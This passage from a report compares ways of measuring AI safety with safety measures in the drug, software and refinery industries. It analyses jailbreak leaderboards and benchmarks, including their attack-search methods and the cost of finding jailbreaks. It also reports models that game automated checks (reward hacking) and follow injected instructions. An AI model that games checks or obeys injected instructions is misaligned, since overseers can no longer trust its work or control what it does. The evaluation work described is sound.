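AI products also face attackers who search for jailbreaks and share the ones that work, whereas other drivers rarely look for manoeuvres that would make a robotaxi crash. A rare failure can become common as soon as someone publishes the method, so past incident rates predict future ones less reliably for AI products than for self-driving cars.

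The biggest difference is that AI testing has no agreed unit like the mile. A mile is the same length for every company, and researchers can use crash records to adjust for some miles being riskier than others. A conversation with an AI model may be one question about spelling or a full day of work on a company's software, and a useful measure of exposure may differ by product. The choice of unit can also change the result. Suppose two vendors each have 10 incidents in a million conversations of ten messages each. If one divides by conversations and the other by messages, the second will appear ten times safer.

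## How do other industries compare firms' safety work?

Other industries have set out to compare firms' safety work, or to hold every firm to the same standard, whereas California never meant people to rank self-driving companies by its figures. These industries have used three designs. Software companies compare the security activities they carry out. Drug regulators set a minimum number of patients who should take a medicine before approval. Builders, refineries and chemical plants compare their accident records.

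| Scheme | What it counts | Who collects the data | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSIMM (software) | Which of 128 security activities a firm carries out | Consultants from the company that sells the assessment | Totals for the whole group |
| ICH E1 (medicines) | Patients who took the drug, and for how long | The drug company, for regulators to review | The minimum, and usually the number of patients for each approved drug |
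| Recordable injury rate (most industries) | Injuries per 200,000 hours worked | Each employer | Whatever the employer reports to clients and investors |
| API RP 754 (refineries and chemical plants) | Dangerous releases, sorted by severity | Each company, which can send its figures to a trade association | Summaries of the data |

### Counting activities

The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM) is a study of what companies do to make their software secure. It began in 2008 with nine companies. McGraw, who founded it with two colleagues, describes it in *BSIMM* as a reflection of software security, not a how-to guide. The study now belongs to Black Duck, a software-security company that sells the assessments.

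Black Duck (2026) announced the 16th edition in February. It covers 111 organisations with about 223,700 developers and 91,200 applications. The list of 128 activities includes hiring outsiders to attack the firm's software (penetration testing) and requiring a review of all new code.

*Infiltrating Security into Development* (Weir, Migues and colleagues, 2021) explains how an assessment works. Consultants interview about 20 people at a firm, including the head of its software-security group and staff whose work the security rules affect. They record which activities the firm carries out and give it a scorecard comparing it with similar firms. Each assessment takes about a month of one consultant's time.

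Black Duck's *Building Security in Maturity Model (BSIMM)* shows outsiders only the totals across firms. In the previous edition's scorecard, 104 of 121 firms used outside penetration testers, but only six built tests around the ways an attacker might abuse the software. The most common range was 31 to 40 activities per firm. A firm that carries out 35 can see that its score is typical and which common activities it lacks.

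This design gives firms no reason to inflate their testing volume. Each activity counts once, so running another 100,000 automated scans adds nothing to the score, and someone from outside the firm determines whether the activity takes place. But a yes-or-no record doesn't measure quality. Two firms that hire penetration testers get the same mark for that activity, even if one hires better testers and gives them more time.

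The BSIMM team also does not compare individual firms' programmes across industries, according to a Security Magazine article on an earlier edition of BSIMM. Banks, for example, do more compliance work than most software companies because they face more regulation.

The main objection to BSIMM is that carrying out security activities doesn't necessarily make a firm secure. A practitioner wrote on Securosis, a security research site, that BSIMM is "more of a survey" than a maturity model, and that a practice isn't right just because big companies follow it. They also found that small firms often need only a few basic activities.

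BSIMM's data can't resolve this objection, because they cover what firms do and not how often attackers succeed against them. Weir and colleagues found 12 activities that developers adopt early, together and most often, and concluded from this popularity that they are probably the most cost-effective. Better evidence comes from two studies they cite of healthcare organisations, one covering 2,386 of them. Both found that security spending before an incident was associated with lower failure rates than spending after one. All BSIMM activities are the kind done before an incident, but neither study tested whether firms with higher BSIMM scores have fewer breaches.

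A falling score can be misleading too. Some firms that were assessed more than once had dropped mandatory code review. Weir and colleagues suggest that developers were taking over security work that a central team used to enforce. If so, the firms' software may have been no less secure.

BSIMM's clearest achievement is a common vocabulary, which lets a security manager show the board what other firms do. Between 2015 and 2020, participating firms roughly doubled their use of activities that prevent flaws and increased their use of activities that detect flaws by about 30%. Weir and colleagues attribute the growth to regulation and rising threats, so it isn't clear how much BSIMM contributed.

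Nobody outside the project can check these results. Weir and colleagues worked under non-disclosure agreements, and two of the four researchers belonged to the BSIMM team. Black Duck also has a commercial interest in customers finding gaps that they will pay to fill.

The set of participating firms also changes between editions. Black Duck's *BSIMM14 Report* (2023) covered 130 firms, after 23 had joined and 23 had left. The next edition covered 121, and the newest covers 111. Black Duck reports that nearly 30% more organisations now produce a list of the components in their software, but some of that rise could come from the change in participants.

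It is hard to assemble a large enough group of firms to compare. The *Benchmark Report* from a rival scheme run by OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, had only 30 assessments, mostly of multinationals. It warns that its average score of 1.44 out of 3 is probably too high to represent smaller firms.

### Setting a minimum

Drug regulators check whether enough people have taken a drug for long enough to reveal its common side effects, rather than ranking companies by the size of their trials. The ICH E1 guideline sets out how many people usually need to be studied, and for how long, when a drug treats a non-life-threatening condition and is taken for more than six months. Regulators and drug companies from Europe, the United States and Japan agreed on it in the 1990s, and the FDA's *The Extent of Population Exposure Required to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995) put it into effect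 in the United States.

The European Medicines Agency's *Population Exposure* (1995), the European text, says about 1,500 people should take a drug in total, including those who take it only briefly. Between 300 and 600 should take it for six months, and at least 100 for a year. The long-term patients must take doses that doctors would prescribe.

By the rule of three, if none of the 100 year-long patients has a serious side effect, the true rate is probably no higher than 3%. The same reasoning gives the chance that a trial will include at least one case of a side effect:

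| True frequency of the side effect | Among 1,500 patients | Among 300 patients (six months) | Among 100 patients (one year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 78% | 26% | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 14% | 3% | 1% |

The trials will almost certainly reveal a side effect that affects one patient in 100 within weeks. If the same side effect takes nearly a year to appear, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 long-term patients will have it. Under the guideline, trials before approval are not expected to characterise side effects that affect fewer than one patient in 1,000.

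Showing that the drug caused a case is also harder than observing the case. Suppose that 1% of patients would have a heart attack during the trial anyway, and the drug raises this to 1.1%. Among 1,500 patients, doctors would expect 16 or 17 heart attacks instead of 15, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Trials in which some patients take a placebo are therefore preferable under the guideline, because they show how often the problem occurs without the drug.

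The numbers are partly a matter of judgement, and the guideline describes the 100-patient figure that way. Under the guideline, regulators may want more patients if animal studies suggest late side effects, if a similar drug has caused a rare but serious one, or if healthy people will take the drug for a small benefit. They may accept fewer if the disease is rare. Japan accepts as few as 500 patients in all because it requires companies to keep monitoring the drug after launch.

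A minimum number of patients keeps companies from competing to enroll the most, because they get no credit for exceeding it. Companies with 1,500 and 5,000 patients both meet the guideline, so neither can improve its rank by enrolling patients the trial doesn't need. But a minimum doesn't help anyone choose between two drugs that both meet it.

Drug companies don't seem to have stopped testing as soon as they reached the minimum number of patients, which could happen when an industry sets a minimum. Of 84 new medicines for long-term use, 68 had been tested on at least 300 patients for six months and at least 1,000 in all. The median number of patients was 2,338, well above the guideline's 1,500. Some of the extra patients were probably there to show that the drug worked, which can take a larger trial than the safety guideline requires.

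### Comparing injury records

A firm's accident record seems a more direct measure of safety than its activities or the size of its tests. In the United States, the standard measure is the total recordable incident rate:

rate = recordable cases × 200,000 / hours worked

A work-related injury or illness is generally recordable if it needs more than first aid or leads to days off, restricted duties or a transfer. A hundred full-time employees work about 200,000 hours in a year, so a rate of 2 means about two workers in a hundred had a recordable injury or illness that year.

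Every employer uses the same federal definition of the total recordable incident rate (TRIR), which avoids the problem that Apple and Waymo had with disengagements. Companies use the rate to choose contractors, judge managers and report to their boards, and it can affect their insurance premiums. But *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2021) found that chance accounts for almost all the variation in the rate over the periods that companies normally use.

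Injuries are rare enough that luck greatly affects a firm's injury rate. A firm with 100 full-time workers that averages one recordable injury a year has a 37% chance of no injuries in any given year, a 37% chance of one, and a 26% chance of two or more. Its rate could double or fall to zero without any change in how safely people work.

Hallowell and colleagues therefore argue that companies should report a range. For rare injuries, their formula for a 95% range simplifies to

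(x + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(x + 0.96)) × 200,000 / hours worked

where x is the number of injuries. They apply their method to three invented companies:

| Company | Injuries | Hours worked | Rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 35 to 1,129 |
| B | 7 | 980,000 | 1.4 | 0.69 to 2.95 |
| C | 24 | 6 million | 0.8 | 0.54 to 1.19 |

Company B looks almost twice as dangerous as Company C, but if the two were equally safe, chance alone would make B look at least this much worse about 13% of the time. A client might well reject B because of this difference. A company would need about 300 million hours of work, or 150,000 people working full-time for a year, to narrow a rate of 1.0 to between 0.95 and 1.05.

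The researchers also tested the rate on 15 years of monthly counts of injuries, deaths and hours worked from ten construction companies. For each company, they fitted several statistical models to past rates, chose the one that fitted best, and checked how well it predicted rates not used in the fitting. The best models predicted the observed rate in only 2% to 4% of trials, so the researchers concluded that the rate was 96% to 98% random. They needed at least 100 months of data, more than eight years, for reasonable predictions.

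The study gives the total as 3.26 trillion hours of work, which can't be right because it would require more than 100 million full-time workers at ten companies. The real total may have been 3.26 billion hours, which would require about 109,000 workers. The period the records cover is also uncertain, since Hallowell and colleagues' 2020 version mentions 17 years of data. These discrepancies are a reason for caution about the results from real records, but they don't affect the ranges in the table, which anyone can recalculate.

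The phrase "almost entirely random" can also overstate the study's finding. Two companies' rates may be unpredictable from month to month and still differ in the long run. The study shows that a few months or years of data are usually not enough to detect such a difference, especially when the companies' rates are similar. Hallowell and colleagues accept that the rate can be useful for comparing whole industries over long periods.

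They also found no association between a company's injury rate and its deaths. This contradicts an old belief in the safety profession that minor and fatal accidents occur in fixed proportions and share the same causes. Because deaths are much rarer than injuries, ten companies' records could be too few to reveal a weak link. Still, a cut that needs four stitches counts the same as a death in the injury rate, and a near miss that could have killed someone doesn't count at all, so there is little reason to expect the rate to track fatal risks closely.

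Oguz Erkal and Hallowell (2023) point out in *Measuring & Monitoring Safety Performance With High-Energy Control Assessments* that companies have used the injury rate to compare firms for more than 50 years, though nobody explicitly intended it for that purpose. They propose checking whether effective protection is in place wherever a hazard has enough energy to cause serious harm. *Going Beyond TRIR to Measure and Improve Safety and Health Performance* (2026), a podcast from the American Society of Safety Professionals, recommends these checks as part of a broader set of measures.

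### Separating public figures from internal ones

Refineries and chemical plants also need to track leaks, fires and explosions, which can kill many people at once but happen too rarely to show up in most years' injury figures. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates such accidents, called for common safety indicators across the industry. Its 2007 recommendation, quoted in *Process Safety Indicators for Major Accident Prevention* (Keim, 2012), asked for some indicators that companies could report publicly nationwide and others for use at individual plants.

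The American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, responded with Recommended Practice 754, or RP 754. The standard drew on definitions that the Center for Chemical Process Safety had published in 2007, and CCPS later aligned its own guide with the standard so that companies could use either one and classify an accident the same way. API's *Recommended Practice 754* describes the current edition, from 2021, which sorts indicators into four tiers:

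| Tier | What it covers | Who defines it | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with serious effects, such as a death or more than $100,000 of fire damage | The standard | Public reporting and comparing firms |
| 2 | Releases with smaller effects, such as a recordable injury or more than $2,500 of fire damage | The standard | Public reporting and comparing firms |
| 3 | Events that put safety systems to the test | Each company | Internal |
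| 4 | Weaknesses in management and day-to-day discipline | Each company | Internal |

Companies share the same definitions for Tiers 1 and 2 but write their own for Tiers 3 and 4. Every company counts a Tier 1 fire by the same damage threshold, so two companies can compare their counts. In Tier 4, one company might track late inspections and another might track unfinished training. Each can use its own figure to improve, but comparing the two figures would be meaningless. API considers Tiers 3 and 4 suitable for comparing sites within one company, where managers can enforce a single definition.

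Tier 2 also makes small numbers less of a problem, because minor releases happen more often than major ones. Hallowell and colleagues' finding about deaths is a reason not to assume that frequent small accidents predict rare large ones. The assumption is more plausible for releases, since a small leak and a large one can start with the same corroded pipe, whereas a cut finger and a fatal fall share few causes.

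The standard has separate annexes that adapt its definitions to pipelines, filling stations and drilling. According to the CSB, the 2021 edition also made companies weight accidents by severity, so a catastrophe no longer counts the same as a modest fire.

The industry largely wrote these rules for itself. The United Steelworkers union, which the CSB had asked to develop the standard jointly with API, left the drafting committee in August 2009. The CSB says the union left in protest at the committee's unbalanced membership. The CSB also found that the committee had no community leaders, regulators or environmental groups, although API had invited a broad range of people.

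RP 754 has given companies a shared definition of a serious accident, and API has published summaries of the data for 2018 to 2022. It is harder to tell whether the standard has made refineries safer, because the number of reported accidents could also rise or fall as companies got better or worse at reporting them.

### What each design would mean for AI testing

An AI version of BSIMM would record what vendors do to test their products. Assessors could ask whether a vendor tests the finished product as well as the model, checks that its fixes work, and measures how often its testers find a flaw that is known to be there. A vendor would learn which common practices it lacked without having to publish its weaknesses.

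Privacy would be difficult to protect, however. Weir and colleagues could not share even anonymised data on 211 firms, because someone might have identified the firms. Only a handful of vendors build the most capable models, so a group average would reveal a lot about each of them. The design would work better for the thousands of companies that deploy models, which could compare themselves with others in their industry. Buyers would gain little unless companies chose to share their scorecards.

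An AI version of ICH E1 would set a minimum amount of testing. For example, a regulator could ask firms to test each kind of harm with 300 varied, independent requests, which would probably reveal any failure that occurs at least 1% of the time. The European Union already sets a minimum of 20 business days for most model evaluations, but this measures only time.

The minimum would have to define what counts toward it, because a vendor can generate 300 near-copies of one request in seconds, while a drug company has to recruit each patient. ICH E1 specifies doses and durations, and an AI rule would similarly have to specify how varied the requests must be and which safeguards are switched on. It would also have to apply again after major updates, because an AI product can change every few months while an approved drug stays the same chemical.

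Attackers can repeat a rare failure on purpose, so testing a minimum number of ordinary requests would reveal little about misuse. A regulator would also have to set a minimum amount of testing by skilled attackers. The guideline's exceptions are easier to copy. Products that could do more damage would need more testing, and a vendor that monitors its product closely after release might need less beforehand, as in Japan.

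Comparing records would mean counting incidents per conversation or per task. Chance would be less of a problem for popular AI products than for builders, because the products have much more exposure. In the invented example of Northfield and Southmoor, the formula for injuries gives Northfield a range of 1.6 to 2.4 incidents per million conversations and Southmoor a range of 2.7 to 9.2. The ranges don't overlap, so even with only one month of data, luck is unlikely to explain the gap. Chance would still be a problem for small deployments. A bank's assistant with Southmoor's rate and 20,000 conversations a month would have no incidents in about nine months out of ten, so its monthly rate would depend almost entirely on chance.

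Undetected incidents would distort the comparison more than chance would. Vendors find many AI incidents only by looking for them, so the vendor that monitors most carefully could report the highest rate. RP 754 limits this problem in Tier 1 by counting events that are hard to miss or hide, such as deaths, evacuations and expensive fires. An AI equivalent could start with incidents that are similarly hard to miss or hide, such as deleted databases or unauthorised payments, and count jailbreaks that a monitor caught in time only as an internal measure.

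Testing hours would fall into Tier 4 under such a scheme, since each vendor decides what to count. The effort figures that AI vendors now publish are therefore the kind that refineries keep for internal use. It would be better to check these figures against a minimum than to rank vendors by them, because a minimum can expose a vendor that has barely tested its product without rewarding another for logging more hours. To learn which of two adequately tested products is safer, buyers would need incident rates or a common test like car crash tests.

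## Can every product be given the same test instead?

An outside tester can put the same effort into testing every product and compare the results, instead of comparing how hard vendors searched for failures. In this approach, called a common test, one tester chooses the harmful requests, decides what counts as a failure and stops at the same point for every vendor, which removes most of the problems with units and definitions.

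AI has no generally accepted test of this kind. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, by researchers at the policy research organisation GovAI, states that there is no agreed way to compare these safeguards across models and deployments. Three organisations still published rankings in the second half of 2026, each using different tests. Car insurers and antivirus companies had already faced some of the same problems.

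### Crash tests and antivirus tests

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, crash-tests new cars and publishes ratings. In 2012 it added a test in which the outer quarter of a car's front, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph. Many models did badly, and carmakers strengthened them.

In 2016 IIHS ran the same crash on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that all had its top rating for protecting the driver. Only one would have earned that rating for the passenger. In the worst case, Toyota's RAV4, the crash pushed the structure about 13 inches further into the cabin on the passenger side than on the driver's side. IIHS began rating the passenger side the following year.

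The original ratings were accurate, because the strengthened cars did protect drivers better. But companies can see from a published test exactly what will earn a good grade, and some carmakers improved that and little else. Anyone who took the driver's-side rating as a rating of the whole car would have been wrong about the passenger seat.

Antivirus companies had trouble agreeing on what a fair test was. A product's score can depend on which malicious programs the tester picks, how old they are, and whether the product can go online for updates. In 2008, rival vendors and testing laboratories set up the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) to agree on rules. Under the standard it adopted in 2018, testers tell vendors about a test in advance, publish their plan, and let vendors comment.

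Shared rules make it harder for a vendor to dismiss a bad result, but they also give vendors influence over the people who test them. In September 2018 NSS Labs, a testing company, sued AMTSO and three vendors, alleging that they had conspired to boycott testers who did not follow the standard. NSS Labs dropped the case in 2019.

### FAR.AI's price for a jailbreak

FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, launched its AI Security Leaderboard in July 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes running the same 1,500 attacks on four leading models. The researchers built the attacks by combining 67 components, most adapted from public sources. A program assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together the other 500.

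The attacks were tried on 360 harmful requests, split evenly between five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests (54 out of 72) in any one area.

Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers tested in stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests in each area. If it succeeded on at least half, they tried it on 24 requests, and if it succeeded on half of those, they tried it on all 72.

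| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The gap between the two pairs of models is far too large to be chance, and comparing the vendors' own testing hours could not have revealed it. More than three-quarters of the expert's attacks worked as universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, while none did on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

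All four models were tested under nearly the same conditions, except that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran the first stage at a medium reasoning level and the other two ran it at a high one. More reasoning usually makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this difference put the two strongest models at a slight disadvantage and can't explain why they did better.

FAR.AI also used the attacks to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a model's safeguards must stop every known or easily found attack of these kinds from reliably getting dangerous help in the five areas. Timm and colleagues set the standard at the level of defences that some vendors already use and have described publicly. They stress that a model can meet the standard and still be insecure, but that any model failing it has weaknesses its vendor could have prevented.

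FAR.AI's standard sets a bar for results, whereas the minimum number of patients for a new drug sets one for the amount of testing. A vendor could meet FAR.AI's standard without publishing how many hours it spent testing, and can't meet it by running more tests unless it fixes the problems they reveal.

### How firm the prices are

The $58 and $278 are averages. FAR.AI divided what it spent on random attacks against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which implies a total of about $3,700 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, however, and must spend money confirming that it works reliably. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost of finding and confirming a first jailbreak in a single area:

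| Model | Attacker who screens attacks cheaply first | Attacker who fully tests every attack |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 to $206 | $719 to $954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 to $581 | $1,900 to $6,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

The ranges for Grok and Gemini leave out biology, where the estimate was over $14,200 for every model. The models rank in the same order under each method, but the size of the gap differs. FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives the spread as more than a hundredfold. The $14,200 bound is more than a hundred times Grok's $58, but only a little over twice Gemini's most expensive estimate.

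The methods also differ on where Grok is weakest. Cyber is its cheapest area by average cost ($24) but the most expensive of the four areas in the table's first column ($206). This may be because the second method gives little credit for near-copies of the same jailbreak.

The $14,200 figure comes from applying the rule of three to the searches that found nothing in Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. If a universal jailbreak exists, the researchers are 95% confident that an attacker using their method would have to spend at least that much. The bound is the same for both models, so it doesn't show which is harder to break.

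The random search alone also can't rule out a large number of undiscovered jailbreaks. After 1,000 random attacks with no success, the upper bound on the share of such attacks that are universal jailbreaks is about 0.3%. The 67 components have more than 100 million valid combinations, so about 300,000 of them could be universal jailbreaks, though there may be none.

FAR.AI's automated judges undercounted successful attacks, which made the test's 75% threshold harder to reach. When people checked 600 responses, they found that the judges had missed 23.6% of the successful attacks and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed ones as successful. If the judges' misses were spread evenly, an attack would have to succeed on about 98% of requests to score 75%.

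In biology, the judges missed a third of the successes. At that rate, even an attack that worked every time would score about 67% and fail to qualify. The miss rate must have varied, because ten expert-built attacks did qualify in biology against Grok 4.3, an older model. Still, the lack of universal jailbreaks is weaker evidence of safety in biology than in cyber, where the judges missed about 11% of successes.

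FAR.AI said in its launch statement that $58 was enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from Grok "across every domain we tested". If this means that Grok helped reliably, the claim goes beyond the results, because neither the random nor the expert-built attacks included a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

Rohin Shah, who directs safety research at Google DeepMind, told WIRED that the leaderboard results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's security, because not all jailbreaks are equally severe. Anthropic credited its investment in safeguards. OpenAI and SpaceXAI did not respond.

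Shah has a point about severity, because FAR.AI checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct or would have helped an attacker do something new. Some of the chemistry and explosives requests could also have had legitimate uses. These limitations matter less when comparing models, because Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood attacks using the same requests.

FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard as vendors release new models. By December 2026 all four vendors had released new models, and the July prices do not apply to them. One release can change which weaknesses a vendor's model has. Grok 4.5 no longer had the ten biology jailbreaks found in Grok 4.3, but random search found a larger number of universal jailbreaks in it overall.

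### Why UK AISI found jailbreaks that FAR.AI did not

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol, but UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of its work on GPT-5.6. Both results can be right because the teams' searches were very different.

FAR.AI wrote its attacks in advance, didn't adjust them after failures, and sent them through the same interface that any paying developer uses. UK AISI's specialists had inside information about OpenAI's safeguards and could change their approach after each attempt. They also tested whether the model would carry out long tasks by itself, while FAR.AI judged only written answers.

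Timing may also have mattered. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of 13 July, after OpenAI had worked to block the jailbreaks that UK AISI reported before launch. FAR.AI was therefore attacking safeguards that UK AISI's findings had already helped to improve.

Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target because searching for one for every attack and request would have been too expensive. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. FAR.AI's test therefore separates weak safeguards from strong ones well but ranks the strong ones poorly.

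Which result matters more depends on the attacker. FAR.AI's result is somewhat reassuring for a company worried about people copying methods from internet forums, but a government worried about a well-funded team with months to work should give more weight to UK AISI's.

A tester could try to combine the two approaches by giving the same skilled team two weeks with every product. This would be fairer than testing each product for however long its vendor allows, but it would not be fully standardised. The team would learn from the first product and be better prepared for the second, and its members might know one vendor's models better. Every vendor would also have to agree to the same access.

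### Different tests, different rankings

Gray Swan, the company that ran Anthropic's bounty for Fable 5, gives models a wider range of tests. By early December 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports. Two of the benchmarks show how much a vendor's rank can depend on the choice of test.

The reward-hacking benchmark measures how often a model cheats on an ordinary task, for example by passing an automatic check without doing the work. The prompt-injection benchmark measures how often hidden hostile instructions change what a model does. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists results from both ends of each ranking:

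| Benchmark | Low rates | High rates |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.8%; Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 4.1% each | Grok 4.7, 50.9%; Gemini 3.8 Flash, 62.8% |
| Prompt injection | Gemini 4 Argon, 2.3%; Gemini 4 Carbon, 2.5% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 64.7%; Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 94.3% |

OpenAI's models took the first four places for reward hacking, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. A Google model scored worst in that test, but two other Google models were among the best at resisting prompt injection. If the two tests were combined into one ranking, Google could move up or down depending on how much each test counted.

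A buyer can avoid that problem by choosing the test that fits the product. For an assistant that reads email from strangers, resistance to prompt injection is essential. For an agent that writes software and reports when it has finished, cheating is the bigger concern.

Small gaps in the reward-hacking ranking may not mean much. The score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. The 3.3-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models could therefore come from a single scenario. But Grok 4.7 must have cheated in at least 13 scenarios to score 50.9%.

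Gray Swan also reports how often attacks get past safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. In November, a single attempt to get help with biological weapons had a 2.9% chance of succeeding against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 6.2% chance against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, someone who made 100 would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and would almost certainly succeed against Neon, so halving the success rate per attempt might not stop a persistent attacker.

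Some of the attacks in these tests come from public competitions, in which people attack models without knowing which company made them. Gray Swan can then repeat these human-devised attacks on every new model. However, the test set favours attacks that worked on the models in past competitions, so a new model with unusual weaknesses could score too well.

In the newest competition, held in November, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the most resistant model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, and 11.4% succeeded against the least resistant, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The Nvidia model also has the highest prompt-injection rate in the table.

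### Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones

A model can get a perfect score on most jailbreak tests by refusing everything. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tried to correct for this in its Safety Index, launched on 1 December 2026. The index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of similar but harmless requests that it answers, and gives more weight to the refusals (*Toward a safer future*, 2026).

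The ranking can depend on how much more they count. The table shows three invented models, using a simple weighted average:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Score if refusals count double | Score if refusals count five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 99% | 60% | 86.0 | 92.5 |
| Helpful | 90% | 95% | 91.7 | 90.8 |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 66.7 | 83.3 |

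The helpful model scores higher under the first weighting, and the cautious one scores higher under the second. Neither weighting is wrong, since a children's homework service might prefer the cautious model, while a hospital whose staff ask about poisons every day might find it useless. Buyers would do better to look at the two rates separately than to rely on the combined score.

The index uses four public sets of tests and a fifth that Artificial Analysis wrote to check whether refusals hold up under common attacks. It covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. Artificial Analysis left out subjects such as bias and manipulation, where the right answer is a matter of judgement. Leaving them out makes the scores easier to defend, but a model could score well and still manipulate its users.

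"The same conditions" is harder to define for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their vendors' services, with whatever filters the vendor applies. It runs open-weight models on its own computers without any separate safety filters, because the test is meant to simulate what a motivated attacker could do, and someone who downloads a model can leave the filters out.

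The index tests closed models with their filters and open-weight models without any. This is a fair way to judge the risk of misuse, and may even understate the risk from open-weight models, since an attacker can also retrain a downloaded model to stop refusing. But it could mislead a company choosing a customer-service assistant, because the company might run an open-weight model behind good filters of its own, which the index would not reflect.

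The same difference is also relevant to Gray Swan's results. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that open-weight models fared worst. FAR.AI avoided the issue in its first edition by testing only closed models.

### Training to the test

AI vendors can prepare for a known test more easily than carmakers can. A carmaker has to redesign and rebuild part of a car, but an AI vendor that has the test questions can train its model on them. Four of the five parts of the Artificial Analysis index are public, so vendors can get much of the material.

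Preparing for a test makes a product safer when the vendor fixes the underlying weakness that made its model fail, just as strengthening both sides of a car makes the car safer. It becomes a problem when the model learns to refuse the exact test questions but still answers slightly different ones.

Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data. This helps, but it means outsiders can't check whether the questions are sensible or whether the judge graded the answers correctly. The secrecy is also incomplete, because to test a closed model, Gray Swan has to send its questions to the vendor's computers, where the vendor could in principle record them.

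One compromise is to publish some questions and hold back the rest. Scale AI's *Fortress* has just over 1,000 harmful prompts written by experts, each paired with a harmless one, and about half are public. Artificial Analysis includes a version of *Fortress* in its index. If a model fails on 2% of the public prompts and 12% of equally difficult private ones, its vendor probably trained it on the public set, deliberately or by accident.

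FAR.AI has a related problem because it helps vendors fix what it finds. It gave the companies an unredacted report before publication, which was responsible because the jailbreaks could have helped people build weapons. But a vendor that blocks those attacks would look much better if FAR.AI ran them again. FAR.AI can combine the same components into new attacks, and it intends to revise the Minimal Standard as attacks change. Each revision will make scores harder to compare with earlier ones, as happened when OpenAI changed its criteria for a universal jailbreak.

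### Testers who work for vendors

The people best able to test AI models often earn money from the companies that make them. FAR.AI has tested models for vendors before release. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* describes its work with OpenAI to test GPT-5 and improve the model's safeguards. A year later, FAR.AI's leaderboard placed an OpenAI model in the top two.

That does not show bias, and the size of the gap between the two pairs makes favouritism an unlikely explanation. But readers need to know about the relationship, and FAR.AI has published rules for such work. Its consulting policy, *We are committed to transparency*, sets market rates for commercial developers where practical and limits income from them to 10% of FAR.AI's revenue. FAR.AI also promises to disclose that share and to say when paid work has informed its research.

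FAR.AI's policy allows it to sign confidentiality agreements, so it often can't discuss what it found in a model before release. It refuses any agreement that would limit its comments on publicly available models, but it may still know things from earlier private work that it can't publish.

Gray Swan has closer ties to vendors. An analysis of one of its competitions (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has 17 authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, as well as authors from Gray Swan. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Nvidia makes some of the models that the tracker ranks, and Fakti.bg reports that it helped to introduce 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks.

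Gray Swan also sells protection against the attacks it tests. On 2 December the tracker added prompt-injection results for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL under the label "Gray Swan Cygnet", a name Gray Swan uses for its own protected models. A company in this position gains when its tests make ordinary models look vulnerable and its own product look strong.

Gray Swan has responded by publishing an independence policy with its methodology, a log of changes and a way for outsiders to report errors. It also promises to publish every result. Nvidia's model had the worst prompt-injection score even though Nvidia had a part in the new tests, which is some evidence that Gray Swan doesn't favor its partners. But a policy can't remove the conflict of interest, and outsiders can't check the results by rerunning the benchmark because the test items are private.

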